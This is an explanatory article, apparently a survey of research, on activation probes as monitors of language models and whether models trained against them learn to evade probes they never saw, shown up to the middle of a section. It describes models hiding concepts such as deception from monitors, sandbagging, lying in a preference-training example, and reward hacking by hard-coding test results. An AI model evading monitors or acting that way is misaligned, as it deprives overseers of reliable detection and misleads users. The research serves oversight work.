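# Language models that evade activation monitors they were never trained against, and what a freshly trained probe can still show

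## How probes read a model's activations, and how they come to be used in training

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers, called activations, and predicts whether some concept is present, such as toxicity in the text the network is producing or a contradiction between an answer and information earlier in the conversation. Developers of language models use probes to look for deception, harmful requests and other things that a reader of the output might miss or could check only at great expense. A probe that runs while the model is in use and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold is called an activation monitor. Some researchers have also trained models against probes, so that the models produce activations that score as harmless. This can lead to evasion, where the monitor's score falls but the behaviour it should detect remains. In 2025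 researchers reported that a model trained to hide some concepts from some probes can also hide other concepts from probes fitted afterwards. How much a newly fitted probe can still show about such a model depends on how probes work and how they are used in training.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, typically a thousand or more numbers long, called an activation. Most probes read activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at a single token can carry information about all the text up to that point. For example, the activation for the word "yes" depends on the question that came before it.

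A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

z = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. With only three numbers, for example, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5 give z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the concept is present. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a probability, here about 0.73. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and z measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

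Fitting the probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, for example, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, write replies to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. For 500 replies, they averaged the activations over the reply's tokens, rescaled them to a common range, and fitted the probe by logistic regression. For a reply with label ℓ (1 if toxic, 0 if not), logistic regression assigns the loss −ℓ log σ(z) − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − σ(z)), which is small when the probability agrees with the label and grows without limit as the probability approaches the wrong label. Wehner and Fritz repeated the fit at each layer, kept the layer where the probe separated the two classes best, and used 50 further replies to set the decision boundary.

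Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that fitting a linear classifier this way is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum and miss a direction that separates the examples. Two probes for the same concept can still both work well while relying on rather different directions. When Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes on ten different sets of 500 replies, the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Some of that spread is probably noise from small samples.

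A successful fit shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues note in *Features as Rewards* (2026) that showing the model uses it requires changing the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes too. A probe is also limited by the quality of its labels. Wehner and Fritz's probe learned to predict the text classifier's verdicts, including its mistakes.

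### From token scores to one score for a response

A probe can score every token, but a monitor usually has to classify a whole response. The simplest method is to average the token scores, which works poorly when the concept being probed for occupies a small part of a long text. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token response score 4 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.95, so the monitor classifies the response as harmless.

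*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several alternatives, including a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token. The final score is the highest value this average reaches, which is almost 4 on the invented response. The average is also more sensitive to individual tokens, so a single stray token with a score of 4 in harmless text would raise it to 1.5, enough for a false alarm at a threshold of zero. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses only the middle-layer activation at the last token of the response.

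An attention probe learns both how to score each token and how much each score should count. It uses a separate set of weights for each task, and its final score is the weighted sum of the token scores. An implementation published by the research group EleutherAI gives the probe several "heads", each with its own weighting of the tokens.

A non-linear probe first transforms the activation and then applies the linear formula to the result, z = w·φ(h) + b. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the transformation is φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where E is a matrix, e is a vector and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The boundary between "present" and "absent" can then bend, unlike a linear probe's, which is flat. The paper also tests groups of 16 probes at one layer, where a group flags a token if any of its probes fires.

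All of these probes add little computation, because they use activations the model computes anyway, so even a fairly large probe is practical as a first filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, describes a linear probe that takes the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 together.

### Measuring how well a probe works

Papers on probes often report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a probe gives three toxic replies scores of 3, 1 and −1, and four harmless ones scores of 0, −2, −3 and −4. The toxic reply scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless reply, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

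AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they still cross the alarm threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe in this example catches two of the three toxic replies. If training lowers all seven scores by 3, the probe catches none of them, but the AUROC is still 0.92. Wehner and Fritz suspect that something like this happened to their probes during one kind of training, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

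Recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) is closer to what the operator of a monitor experiences. The operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm, and recall is the share of true cases the monitor then catches. A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more true cases. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector caught about 35% of deceptive responses at an FPR of 0% and 99.8% at an FPR of 25%.

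Rare concepts make a loss of recall hard to notice. Take 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain the concept, and a monitor with a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Recall 95% | Recall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 95 | 30 |
| True cases missed | 5 | 70 |
| False alarms (1% of 99,900) | 999 | 999 |
| Total alarms | 1,094 | 1,029 |

The monitor used to catch nearly all positive cases and now misses most of them, and the number of alarms has dropped by 6%. The number would drop by the same amount if recall stayed the same and the false positive rate drifted from 1% to 0.935%.

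Reviewing every alarm is not enough to show whether the monitor is missing more conversations or the model has improved. A reviewer would notice the share of real alarms falling from 8.7% to 2.9%. But if the model had really improved, so that only 32 conversations contained the concept and the monitor still caught 95% of them, the record would be practically the same. Either way, there would be about 30 real alarms among a thousand false ones. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check conversations that raised no alarm, and even if the monitor is missing more, only about one in 1,400 of those contains a miss.

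### Why developers train on internals

For most of their history, probes were used only to observe models. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes in work on image classifiers, compared them to thermometers and required that measuring never influence the model. In April 2024, Anthropic used the difference between the average activations of two classes of text to build probes for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a cue appears. The probes' AUROC exceeded 99%, but Anthropic cautioned that the training that implanted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to find.

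Training against a probe gives up the thermometer condition. Developers do it because ordinary training rewards outputs that look right, and outputs can look right for the wrong reasons. In one example from Cundy and Gleave's dataset, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the incident is in the assistant's log. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident, and the other reports that all is well and that usage is up 12%. A hurried labeller who hasn't seen the log may well prefer the second, and training on that preference teaches the model to lie. Training on human preferences can teach flattery in a similar way. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, observe that human annotators often favour answers that agree with them, though they may not want a sycophantic model.

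*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* adds the concern that more capable models could comply during training to preserve their behaviour outside it. If the activations distinguish honest from dishonest answers where the text doesn't, a probe supplies information that readers of the text don't have. Probes can also save money. Checking factual claims takes web searches and a strong model as grader, and Prasad and colleagues put their probe-based reward at roughly 90 times cheaper than the grader it imitates. Researchers disagree about whether such gains justify the risk of making the probe less reliable as a monitor.

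### Three routes into training

Probe-based optimization is any training that uses a probe's score to update the model. The score can serve as a penalty in the loss, a reward, or a label, and these uses differ in how directly the training acts on the activations.

A penalty in the loss is the most direct. The loss is the quantity that training drives down, and Wehner and Fritz add the probe's output to the usual one:

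total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

where p(h) is the probability of toxicity according to the probe and λ sets how much it counts. Training works out how each weight in the model would have to change to reduce the total, and because the probe is itself a formula, the calculation runs back through it into the layers below. For a linear probe the result is very simple: the direction that lowers z fastest is −w. The training has the probe's weights in hand and pushes the activation straight against them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a version that stops pushing once a token's score is below −1, and adds a second penalty for changes in how the model predicts harmless text.

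In reinforcement learning the model writes responses, each response earns a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The probe's score can be part of that number without the training ever calculating through the probe. Papadatos and Freedman subtract a multiple of a sycophancy score from the ordinary reward:

new reward = R − λ · S

Their probe sits in the reward model, a separate network that grades the answers. They tested the formula by generating up to 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the test can't show whether a model trained on this reward would learn to evade the probe. Prasad and colleagues did train a model, rewarding it for correcting or retracting false claims. Their probes read the original model's activations as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise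 its reward only by changing what it writes, because its own activations aren't scored.

The third route uses the probe to rank responses. Wehner and Fritz sampled five replies to each of 10,000 prompts and used the probe to score them for toxicity. They marked the lowest-scoring reply to each prompt as preferred and the highest-scoring as rejected. Then, without using the probe again, they trained the model to favour the preferred replies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

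Cundy and Gleave give the probe a smaller role, using it to flag suspected lies for a careful and expensive labeller to review. In their simulation, an undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie beats a truthful answer in about 73% of comparisons. The model therefore still has an incentive to deceive wherever the detector fails. The labels can be used for DPO or to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, in which case the probe's judgement affects the reward indirectly.

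### Frozen, continuously updated, held-out and fresh probes

The meaning of a probe's score after training depends on when the probe was fitted and whether training used it. Suppose a developer wants to make a toxic chat model more civil and has 1,000 labelled replies from it. She fits probe A on the first 500 and trains the model against A. A is a frozen probe if its weights stay fixed during training, and a continuously updated probe if she keeps refitting it to the model's current activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits its probe after every change to the model, starting each time from the probe's latest weights.

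Before training, she also fits probe B on the other 500 replies and sets it aside. B is a held-out probe because the training never uses it, though it was fitted to the same original model as A. After training, she collects activations from the finished model and fits probe C, a fresh probe, on them from scratch.

B and C can give quite different readings of the same model. Training may change where or how the activations encode toxicity, which is called representation drift, and B still measures along the old direction. Its performance can drop for that reason alone, with the concept as easy to find as ever for anyone who looks again. C looks again. Wehner and Fritz measured both kinds, under the names "held-out" and "retrained" probes. (In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, "retrained" has another sense, a probe that starts from scratch after each step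 during training.)

A fresh probe also needs labelled examples. The developer can run stored texts with known labels through the finished model, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does, or she can have the finished model write new replies and label those. Stored texts take less work and give her as many toxic examples as she likes, even if the model has stopped producing any. But using them tests whether the activations differ when the model processes toxic text from elsewhere, and a monitor has to work on text the model writes itself.

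## What it means to evade a monitor never trained against

In the toxicity example, the developer trains her model against probe A and keeps probes B and C out of the training. If B or C later misses toxic replies, she can say that the model evades a monitor that played no part in its training. How much this reveals about the model depends on how that monitor differs from A. It may have learned the same concept from other data, or from the finished model instead of the original one. It may be a different type of classifier, or detect a different concept.

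### Four kinds of unseen probe

Probes A and B differ only in the replies they were trained on. A model can evade A by changing its activations only along A's weight vector, but that may not be enough to evade B. Suppose both weight vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.25 (the average among Wehner and Fritz's ten probes), and a toxic reply scores 3 on both probes. Training that moves the activation 4 units directly against A's weight vector lowers A's score by 4, to −1, but B's by only 4 × 0.25 = 1, to 2. With the threshold at zero, B still flags the reply. If B misses the reply too, the training has changed the activations along more than A's direction. This is still limited evidence about the model, because A and B were trained on the same kind of activations and labels, so one fairly broad change could defeat both.

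A fresh probe such as C is harder to evade, because representation drift alone doesn't defeat it. C's failure is therefore stronger evidence about the model than B's, provided C was trained on texts like the ones it misses. If C was trained on stored comments and fails on replies the model writes in another situation, the activations from both may still encode the concept, but in different ways.

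The claim that a model evades probes with another architecture is stronger still, because different classifiers can use different information. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, harmless texts produce (0, 0), and toxic texts produce either (0, 2) or (0, −2). A linear probe's score at (0, 0) is the average of its scores at the two toxic points, so it can't score both toxic points above zero and the harmless one below. A non-linear probe that computes ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) − 1, where y is the second number, gives 1 at both toxic points and −1 at the harmless one. So a model that evades every linear probe may still be easy to monitor with a slightly more complex one. Attention probes can also give some tokens more weight than others, so a model could lower the average score of a response and still leave a few tokens that an attention probe picks out.

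The strongest claim is that a model trained against toxicity probes also evades a probe for another concept, such as deception. If training changed only how the model represents toxicity, that would explain why B, C and related non-linear probes fail, but not why a deception probe fails too. Toxicity and deception may overlap in the activations, or the model may have learned something general that lowers probe scores for many concepts, including untested ones. Training may also have damaged the activations so much that most probes fail. Checking probes for unrelated concepts, such as the language of the text, helps rule this out.

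A probe can be unseen in several of these ways at once. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness et al., 2025) found that models deliberately trained, as a stress test, to hide everyday concepts from probes also hid safety-relevant ones, such as deception, from probes fitted afterwards. Both the concepts and the probes were new to the models. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, September 2026) reported that monitors refitted to an evasive model stayed accurate on ordinary responses, but the model could still evade them. The evasion mostly did not work against monitors with a different architecture. Keenan and colleagues attribute this to how they trained the models, and warn that a model that became evasive in another way might not have the same weakness.

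### Other reasons a probe goes silent

Suppose the developer finds that probe B now flags far fewer of her model's replies than it used to. This drop alone doesn't establish evasion, because the behaviour may have stopped, the representation may have drifted, or training may have erased the concept from the activations.

If the behaviour has stopped, the model's replies are civil and the probes give them low scores. B and C still give high scores to stored toxic comments that the developer runs through the model, so the probes work as well as before. Toxicity is easy to check because most people can recognise it in a text. Deception is harder, and in Cundy and Gleave's example only someone who has seen the log can spot the lie.

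If the representation has drifted, the model still gives toxic replies. B misses the toxicity in both these replies and the stored comments, while C detects it in both. For an operator who still relies on B, this is as bad as any other evasion. But further training for an unrelated purpose can cause drift without any pressure to hide something, and refitting the probe fixes the problem.

Linear erasure removes everything about a concept that a linear probe could use. At the affected layer, B and C both perform at chance, whatever text the developer gives them. The model may stop writing toxic replies, or it may continue, relying on other layers or on information that only a non-linear probe could read. The developer can't detect the erasure from outputs, but can detect it from activations when a fresh linear probe fails on texts known to be toxic.

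When evasion survives refitting, C fails more selectively. The model still writes toxic replies, and C misses them in some situations, though it does well on the labelled examples the developer used to fit and test it. If she tested C only on stored comments, she would conclude that it works.

| | The model's replies | Old probe B on stored toxic texts | Fresh linear probe C on stored toxic texts | C on the model's own toxic replies |
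|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour has stopped | Civil | Detects | Detects | None to score |
| Representation has drifted | Toxic | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Concept linearly erased | Toxic or civil | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Evasion despite refitting | Toxic | May still detect | Detects | Misses in some situations |

Real training can both reduce toxic replies and make a probe miss more of those that remain. Suppose toxic replies fall from 200 in 1,000 to 100, while drift lowers B's recall from 90% to 45%. B then catches 45 toxic replies, down from 180. At its old recall it would have caught 90, so 90 of the 135 lost alarms are due to the model producing fewer toxic replies, and the other 45 are due to B's lower recall.

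A monitor's score can also change a lot without any training. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, had models repeat one sentence throughout a conversation and scored it each time with monitors for deception and other concepts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores drifted by tens of points over the conversation. This happened even when the model received random numbers as feedback, so the drift was not a sign that the model was hiding anything. Baldelli and colleagues regard it as a known weakness of monitors, which rely on patterns in the text and transfer poorly to unfamiliar contexts. A developer who compares scores before and after training should therefore keep the surrounding conversation the same.

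### From "can be learned" to "will occur"

McGuinness et al. and Keenan et al. set out to make their models evasive, and their results show that such training can succeed. This is evidence against the assumption that a model must leave a concept readable in order to act on it. The results don't show that ordinary development produces evasive models.

For a model to learn to evade a monitor it was never trained against, something in its training would have to reward low probe scores. The model would have to lower its scores by changing how it represents the behaviour rather than by giving the behaviour up. That change would have to work on probes not used in training and persist in the situations where the monitor matters. A developer who trains against a probe supplies the reward, but what the model learns depends on the set-up. With Prasad and colleagues' probes, for instance, the trained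 model could gain nothing by altering its own activations.

A developer who uses probes only for monitoring gives no such reward, so evasion would have to arise some other way. Models may already be able to change their activations during use, without any change to their weights. If so, deliberate training would only strengthen an existing ability, which is how Keenan and colleagues interpret their results. Several studies have tested whether ordinary models have this ability, but most of them did not look at monitors.

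### How far ordinary models control their activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report and control their own activations. They adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each was given up to 256 short sentences about moral and immoral acts, labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's activation lay along some direction, such as the weight vector of a morality probe. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence or shift its activations towards a given label.

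When a model wrote its own sentence, its activations moved in the requested direction, generally further in larger models and deeper layers. The pattern was similar when the researchers fixed the sentence in advance, but the effect was much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Directions were easier to control if they had a clear meaning or if activations varied a lot along them. Li and colleagues estimated that between 32 and 128 dimensions were controllable in one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, far fewer than its activations have.

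Much of the effect in free writing is a change of behaviour. When a model imitates the "moral" label by writing a moral sentence, a morality probe is right to score that sentence as moral. The fixed sentence is a better test of evasion because its content stays the same. Li and colleagues still expect real situations to be closer to free writing, since a model can usually word a response in many ways. If some wordings of a lie score lower than others, a model could defeat a monitor by choosing among them while still lying. Li and colleagues tested only a single attempt by each model to imitate one label, and they left the effect on working safety detectors for later research.

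The first of two disputes in 2026 concerned the reporting task. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) fitted simple classifiers to the model's representation of the input before any layer had processed it, and these predicted the labels about as well as the model did. They also fitted a probe to randomly shuffled morality labels, which gave a direction in the activations with no particular meaning. The accuracy of two Llama models then fell close to that of always guessing the more common label. The models could therefore have succeeded at the original task by recognising moral and immoral sentences, without access to their activations. Singh and colleagues think the control results may have a similar explanation, since models can obviously write a certain kind of text on request.

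The second dispute was about control itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the labelled examples so that the model couldn't use them to work out what the score measured. Four Llama and Qwen models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns, received a number after each turn, and were told to make it as high as possible. The number came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. In some sessions a higher probe score gave a higher number, in others a lower score did, and in a third group the number was random. On the sentiment sentences, the score at the middle layer rose over the conversation under all three kinds of feedback, so most of the rise was not due to the reward. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. The probes were also fairly weak, with an average accuracy of 73%.

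Baldelli and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They scored activations in 42 ways, on a scale where 100 points is roughly the full range of ordinary sentences. In free writing, Google's Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points. When a similarly skilled model wrote the sentences and Gemma only processed them, Gemma's scores moved by about as much. So most of the effect probably came from learning which sentences score well, which another model can also do. When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control over their scores. The other three scored only 0.4 to 1.8 points higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it.

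Whether a model inspects its activations or infers from the text what the monitor measures matters little to someone who runs the monitor, because a low score on an unchanged lie is a failure either way. The objections of Singh and colleagues and of Aoki and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that models have something like self-knowledge more than they weaken the concern about monitors. The size of the effect on a fixed sentence is relevant to both, and it was small in these experiments.

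### Thinking about a word, and not thinking about it

Lindsey (2026) studied nine of Anthropic's Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.1, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic reported the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). In one experiment, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In another experiment, Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In every model tested, the word was more strongly represented in the activations when the model was told to think about it. The word was still represented above its usual level when the model was told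 not to think about it. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable, does not establish their mechanism, and notes that concept injection is unlike anything a model encounters in normal use.

Attempts to repeat the injection experiment on other models have had mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection in large open models, but these often detected an anomaly without being able to identify the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed attempt. Prompts can make a large difference. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised the detection rate in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

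It is also unclear what detection shows. Singh and colleagues gave three open models a further possibility, that someone had tampered with the prompt rather than the activations, and the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that in a small Llama model the injection made "yes" a more likely answer to any question, although other tasks gave evidence of partial introspection. In any case, the risk to a monitor comes from a model's ability to change its own activations, which is different from the ability to notice a change in them.

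The experiment on thinking about a word has replicated better. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same difference between "think" and "don't think" in 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, and *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports it in one more. Among the 14, the effect did not clearly vary with model size. Even the smallest model showed it, which suggests a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks the coming text as important and other parts of the network then attend to it.

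An instruction to suppress a concept has a weaker effect. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy neutral sentences, such as one about a crowded bus, while thinking, or not thinking, about a concept such as bread. Their online summary, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, covers 25 open-weight models. Nearly all could strengthen the concept on request, and most could hold it at roughly the requested intensity. When told not to think about it, almost all only returned it to the level it has when it isn't mentioned.

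Kowalski and colleagues conclude that in simple tasks this control can evade monitors, though imperfectly. That is doubtful under the definition of evasion used here, because if a model copies a sentence about a bus and bread is no more present in its activations than usual, there is nothing about bread for a monitor to detect. One commenter on the summary made a related objection, that the model may store the instruction in another form, such as "avoid bread", which a probe for bread wouldn't pick up.

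A test for evasion requires the monitored behaviour to continue, because a probe's score could also fall if the model stopped the behaviour. The replication with 14 models includes such a test on two of them, using sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. When told to hide what it knew about hazardous topics, Qwen3-32B answered 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% normally. The researchers then added instructions meant to lower a deception probe's score, and checked separately whether the model was still sandbagging. It still sandbagged on about 90% of the questions, and the probe detected the deception about as well as before. The smaller Qwen3-14B gave the same result.

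Other tests on unmodified models gave similar results. Baldelli and colleagues had eight models repeat sentences that a monitor flags, and showed them the monitor's score after every turn. On average over six monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed, and one raised it by about a point. Letting the models reason before each sentence gave noisier results and no lasting control. When Keenan and colleagues only asked unmodified models to suppress their activations, detection stayed mostly the same, although the activations shifted slightly in the direction that would lower the score.

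All of these tests with monitors used open-weight models, and Baldelli and colleagues don't rule out that larger models would do better. The evidence on trends is mixed. Kowalski and colleagues combined their measurements into a controllability score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect control. In Olmo, an open model family with intermediate versions available, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.38 at the end of the main phase. As far as they know, nothing in that training aims at such control. But in five of the seven families they compared, the newest model had the lowest score, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models in the study, scored highest overall.

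## Why a fresh probe is taken as an independent check, premise by premise

After training her chat model against probe A, the developer in the toxicity example fits probe C to the finished model. If C separates toxic from harmless texts about as well as A once did, she may conclude that she can still monitor the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* draws this conclusion from its own fresh probes and states that "oversight is not lost". Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards, but he lists this among the unsettled questions.

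Training could push the activations against A's weights but not against C's, which didn't exist until training was over. C is less independent in other respects. If the developer reuses her labelled examples, C inherits any mistakes in the labels, and it may read the same layer with the same kind of formula.

The argument for relying on C has three premises:

1. If the model still behaves in the unwanted way, its activations still carry information about that behaviour.
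2. If the activations carry the information, a probe of the chosen kind can find it.
3. A probe that finds the information in the examples used for fitting and testing will also find it when the model is in use.

If all three premises are true, a fresh probe will detect unwanted behaviour that survives training, so a fresh probe that works shows that oversight has survived.

The premises the developer needs depend on how C performs. If C works on her labelled examples, she has seen that the information is in the activations and that a linear probe can find it, at least in texts like those, so she needs only premise 3. If C fails, premises 1 and 2 would let her infer that the model has stopped writing toxic replies. If either of them is false, the model may be as toxic as before and C may be unable to detect it.

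### Premise 1: the activations still carry the information

Information theory supports this premise. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, notes that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than the activations that produce it. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If a toxic and a civil reply came from exactly the same activations at some layer, the later layers would compute the same thing in both cases, and only random word choice could make the replies differ.

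*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) was an early demonstration that information can outlast an attempt to remove it. Elazar and Goldberg wanted a network to lose demographic information about the people who wrote the tweets it processed, so that its decisions couldn't depend on that information. This was the opposite of a monitor's purpose, which is to detect information in a network.

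Elazar and Goldberg's network had an encoder, which turned each tweet into a vector, and a main classifier, which used the vector to predict either whether the tweet's emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race, gender or age group from the same vector. Training adjusted the encoder to help the main classifier and hinder the adversary, while the adversary kept learning. This made the adversary much like a continuously updated non-linear probe. Afterwards, Elazar and Goldberg trained a fresh probe, a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the finished encoder's vectors.

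Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. In the run with emojis and race, the adversary ended at 49.0%, as if the information had gone. The new classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets. The other runs had the same pattern, with the adversary close to 50% and the new classifier clearly above it:

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary | Share of above-chance accuracy removed |
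|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

Elazar and Goldberg called the gap surprising and looked for an explanation. A new classifier found the attributes even in the tweets used for adversarial training, so the encoder had not simply learned to clean only those tweets. Accuracy for race was higher still, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in that training. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in only some runs. Five adversaries at once brought accuracy down from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no method removed all the information about the attributes. Some of what remained came from rare words, perhaps because the encoder had not seen them often enough to change how it represented them. Another possible reason is that the adversary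 had to learn from an encoder that kept changing, while the new classifier learned from a fixed one.

This experiment supports premise 1 only indirectly, because it didn't involve a behaviour that depended on race. The encoder could do its main task without information about race and was trained to remove it, but some remained anyway. Information that a behaviour depends on should be harder to remove, because removing it would impair the behaviour. But a classifier with 56% accuracy would be useless as a monitor. A network that Elazar and Goldberg trained directly to predict race from the tweets reached 83.9%.

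Belrose and colleagues measured how much worse a language model predicts text after losing a concept it relies on. In seven models, they removed from each layer's input all the directions that a linear probe could use to tell a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on). In LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Part of speech matters for almost every word, however, and Belrose and colleagues say that much narrower concepts still need testing. Deception matters in far fewer replies, so losing that concept might raise a model's error much less.

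The premise also fails when unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on the concept. Suppose the model in Cundy and Gleave's example tells the chief financial officer that all is well whatever the log contains. It will mislead her whenever there has been an incident. But its answer carries no information about whether there was one, so the data processing inequality doesn't imply that the activations carry any either.

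Ordinary training may produce a milder version of this. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, covers reinforcement learning on coding tasks where a model can cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. The model's activations drifted until they no longer triggered a deception probe, even when the probe's score was not part of the reward. The project's slides link this to a change of belief. Possibly, the model comes to treat hard-coding as a legitimate solution. A deception probe would then have little deception to detect, though the user would still get code that doesn't solve the task. A probe for hard-coding would avoid this problem, because the hard-coded values are in the text the model writes.

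Even when the information exists, a probe may not read the activations that contain it. The data processing inequality applies to everything the later layers can use, which includes the activations of all tokens so far. A probe often reads much less. If C reads only the last token at a middle layer, it will miss information that stays with an earlier token until a later layer retrieves it. The best layer for a probe is also not necessarily the one where the model depends most on the concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time in BERT, an older language model from Google. Erasing it at layer 11 harmed the predictions most, although linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

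Information can also be spread thinly over many tokens. Suppose toxicity raises each token's score by 0.1 on average, and the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads a single token then has an AUROC of 0.53. If the variation is independent from token to token, averaging over 400 tokens reduces the standard deviation to 1/√400 = 0.05 and raises the AUROC to 0.92. The premise holds here for the whole reply, but not for any one activation. The developer would have to let C read all the tokens, and try several layers, before taking its failure as a sign that the information is gone.

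### Premise 2: a probe of the chosen kind can find it

A fresh probe deals well with representation drift. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Harmless texts produce (0, 0) throughout, and toxic texts produce (2, 0) before training and (0, 2) after it. The old probe computes h₁ − 1, and a probe fitted after training computes h₂ − 1:

| Probe | Harmless texts, (0, 0) | Toxic texts before training, (2, 0) | Toxic texts after training, (0, 2) |
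|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe, h₁ − 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fresh probe, h₂ − 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Another old probe, h₁ + h₂ − 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With the threshold at zero, the old probe flags nothing after training, and the fresh probe separates the two kinds of text perfectly. The last row shows that drift can affect some old probes more than others. A held-out probe that happened to weight both numbers would still work.

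Drift of this kind can leave the model's text unchanged. If every part of the network that used the first number now uses the second, and vice versa, the output is exactly the same. Ordinary training rewards only the output, so it does nothing to keep a concept in one place. This helps explain why *The Obfuscation Atlas* found drift both with and without a penalty from the probe. It also fits Wehner and Fritz's observation that retraining their toxicity probes often restored most of the accuracy.

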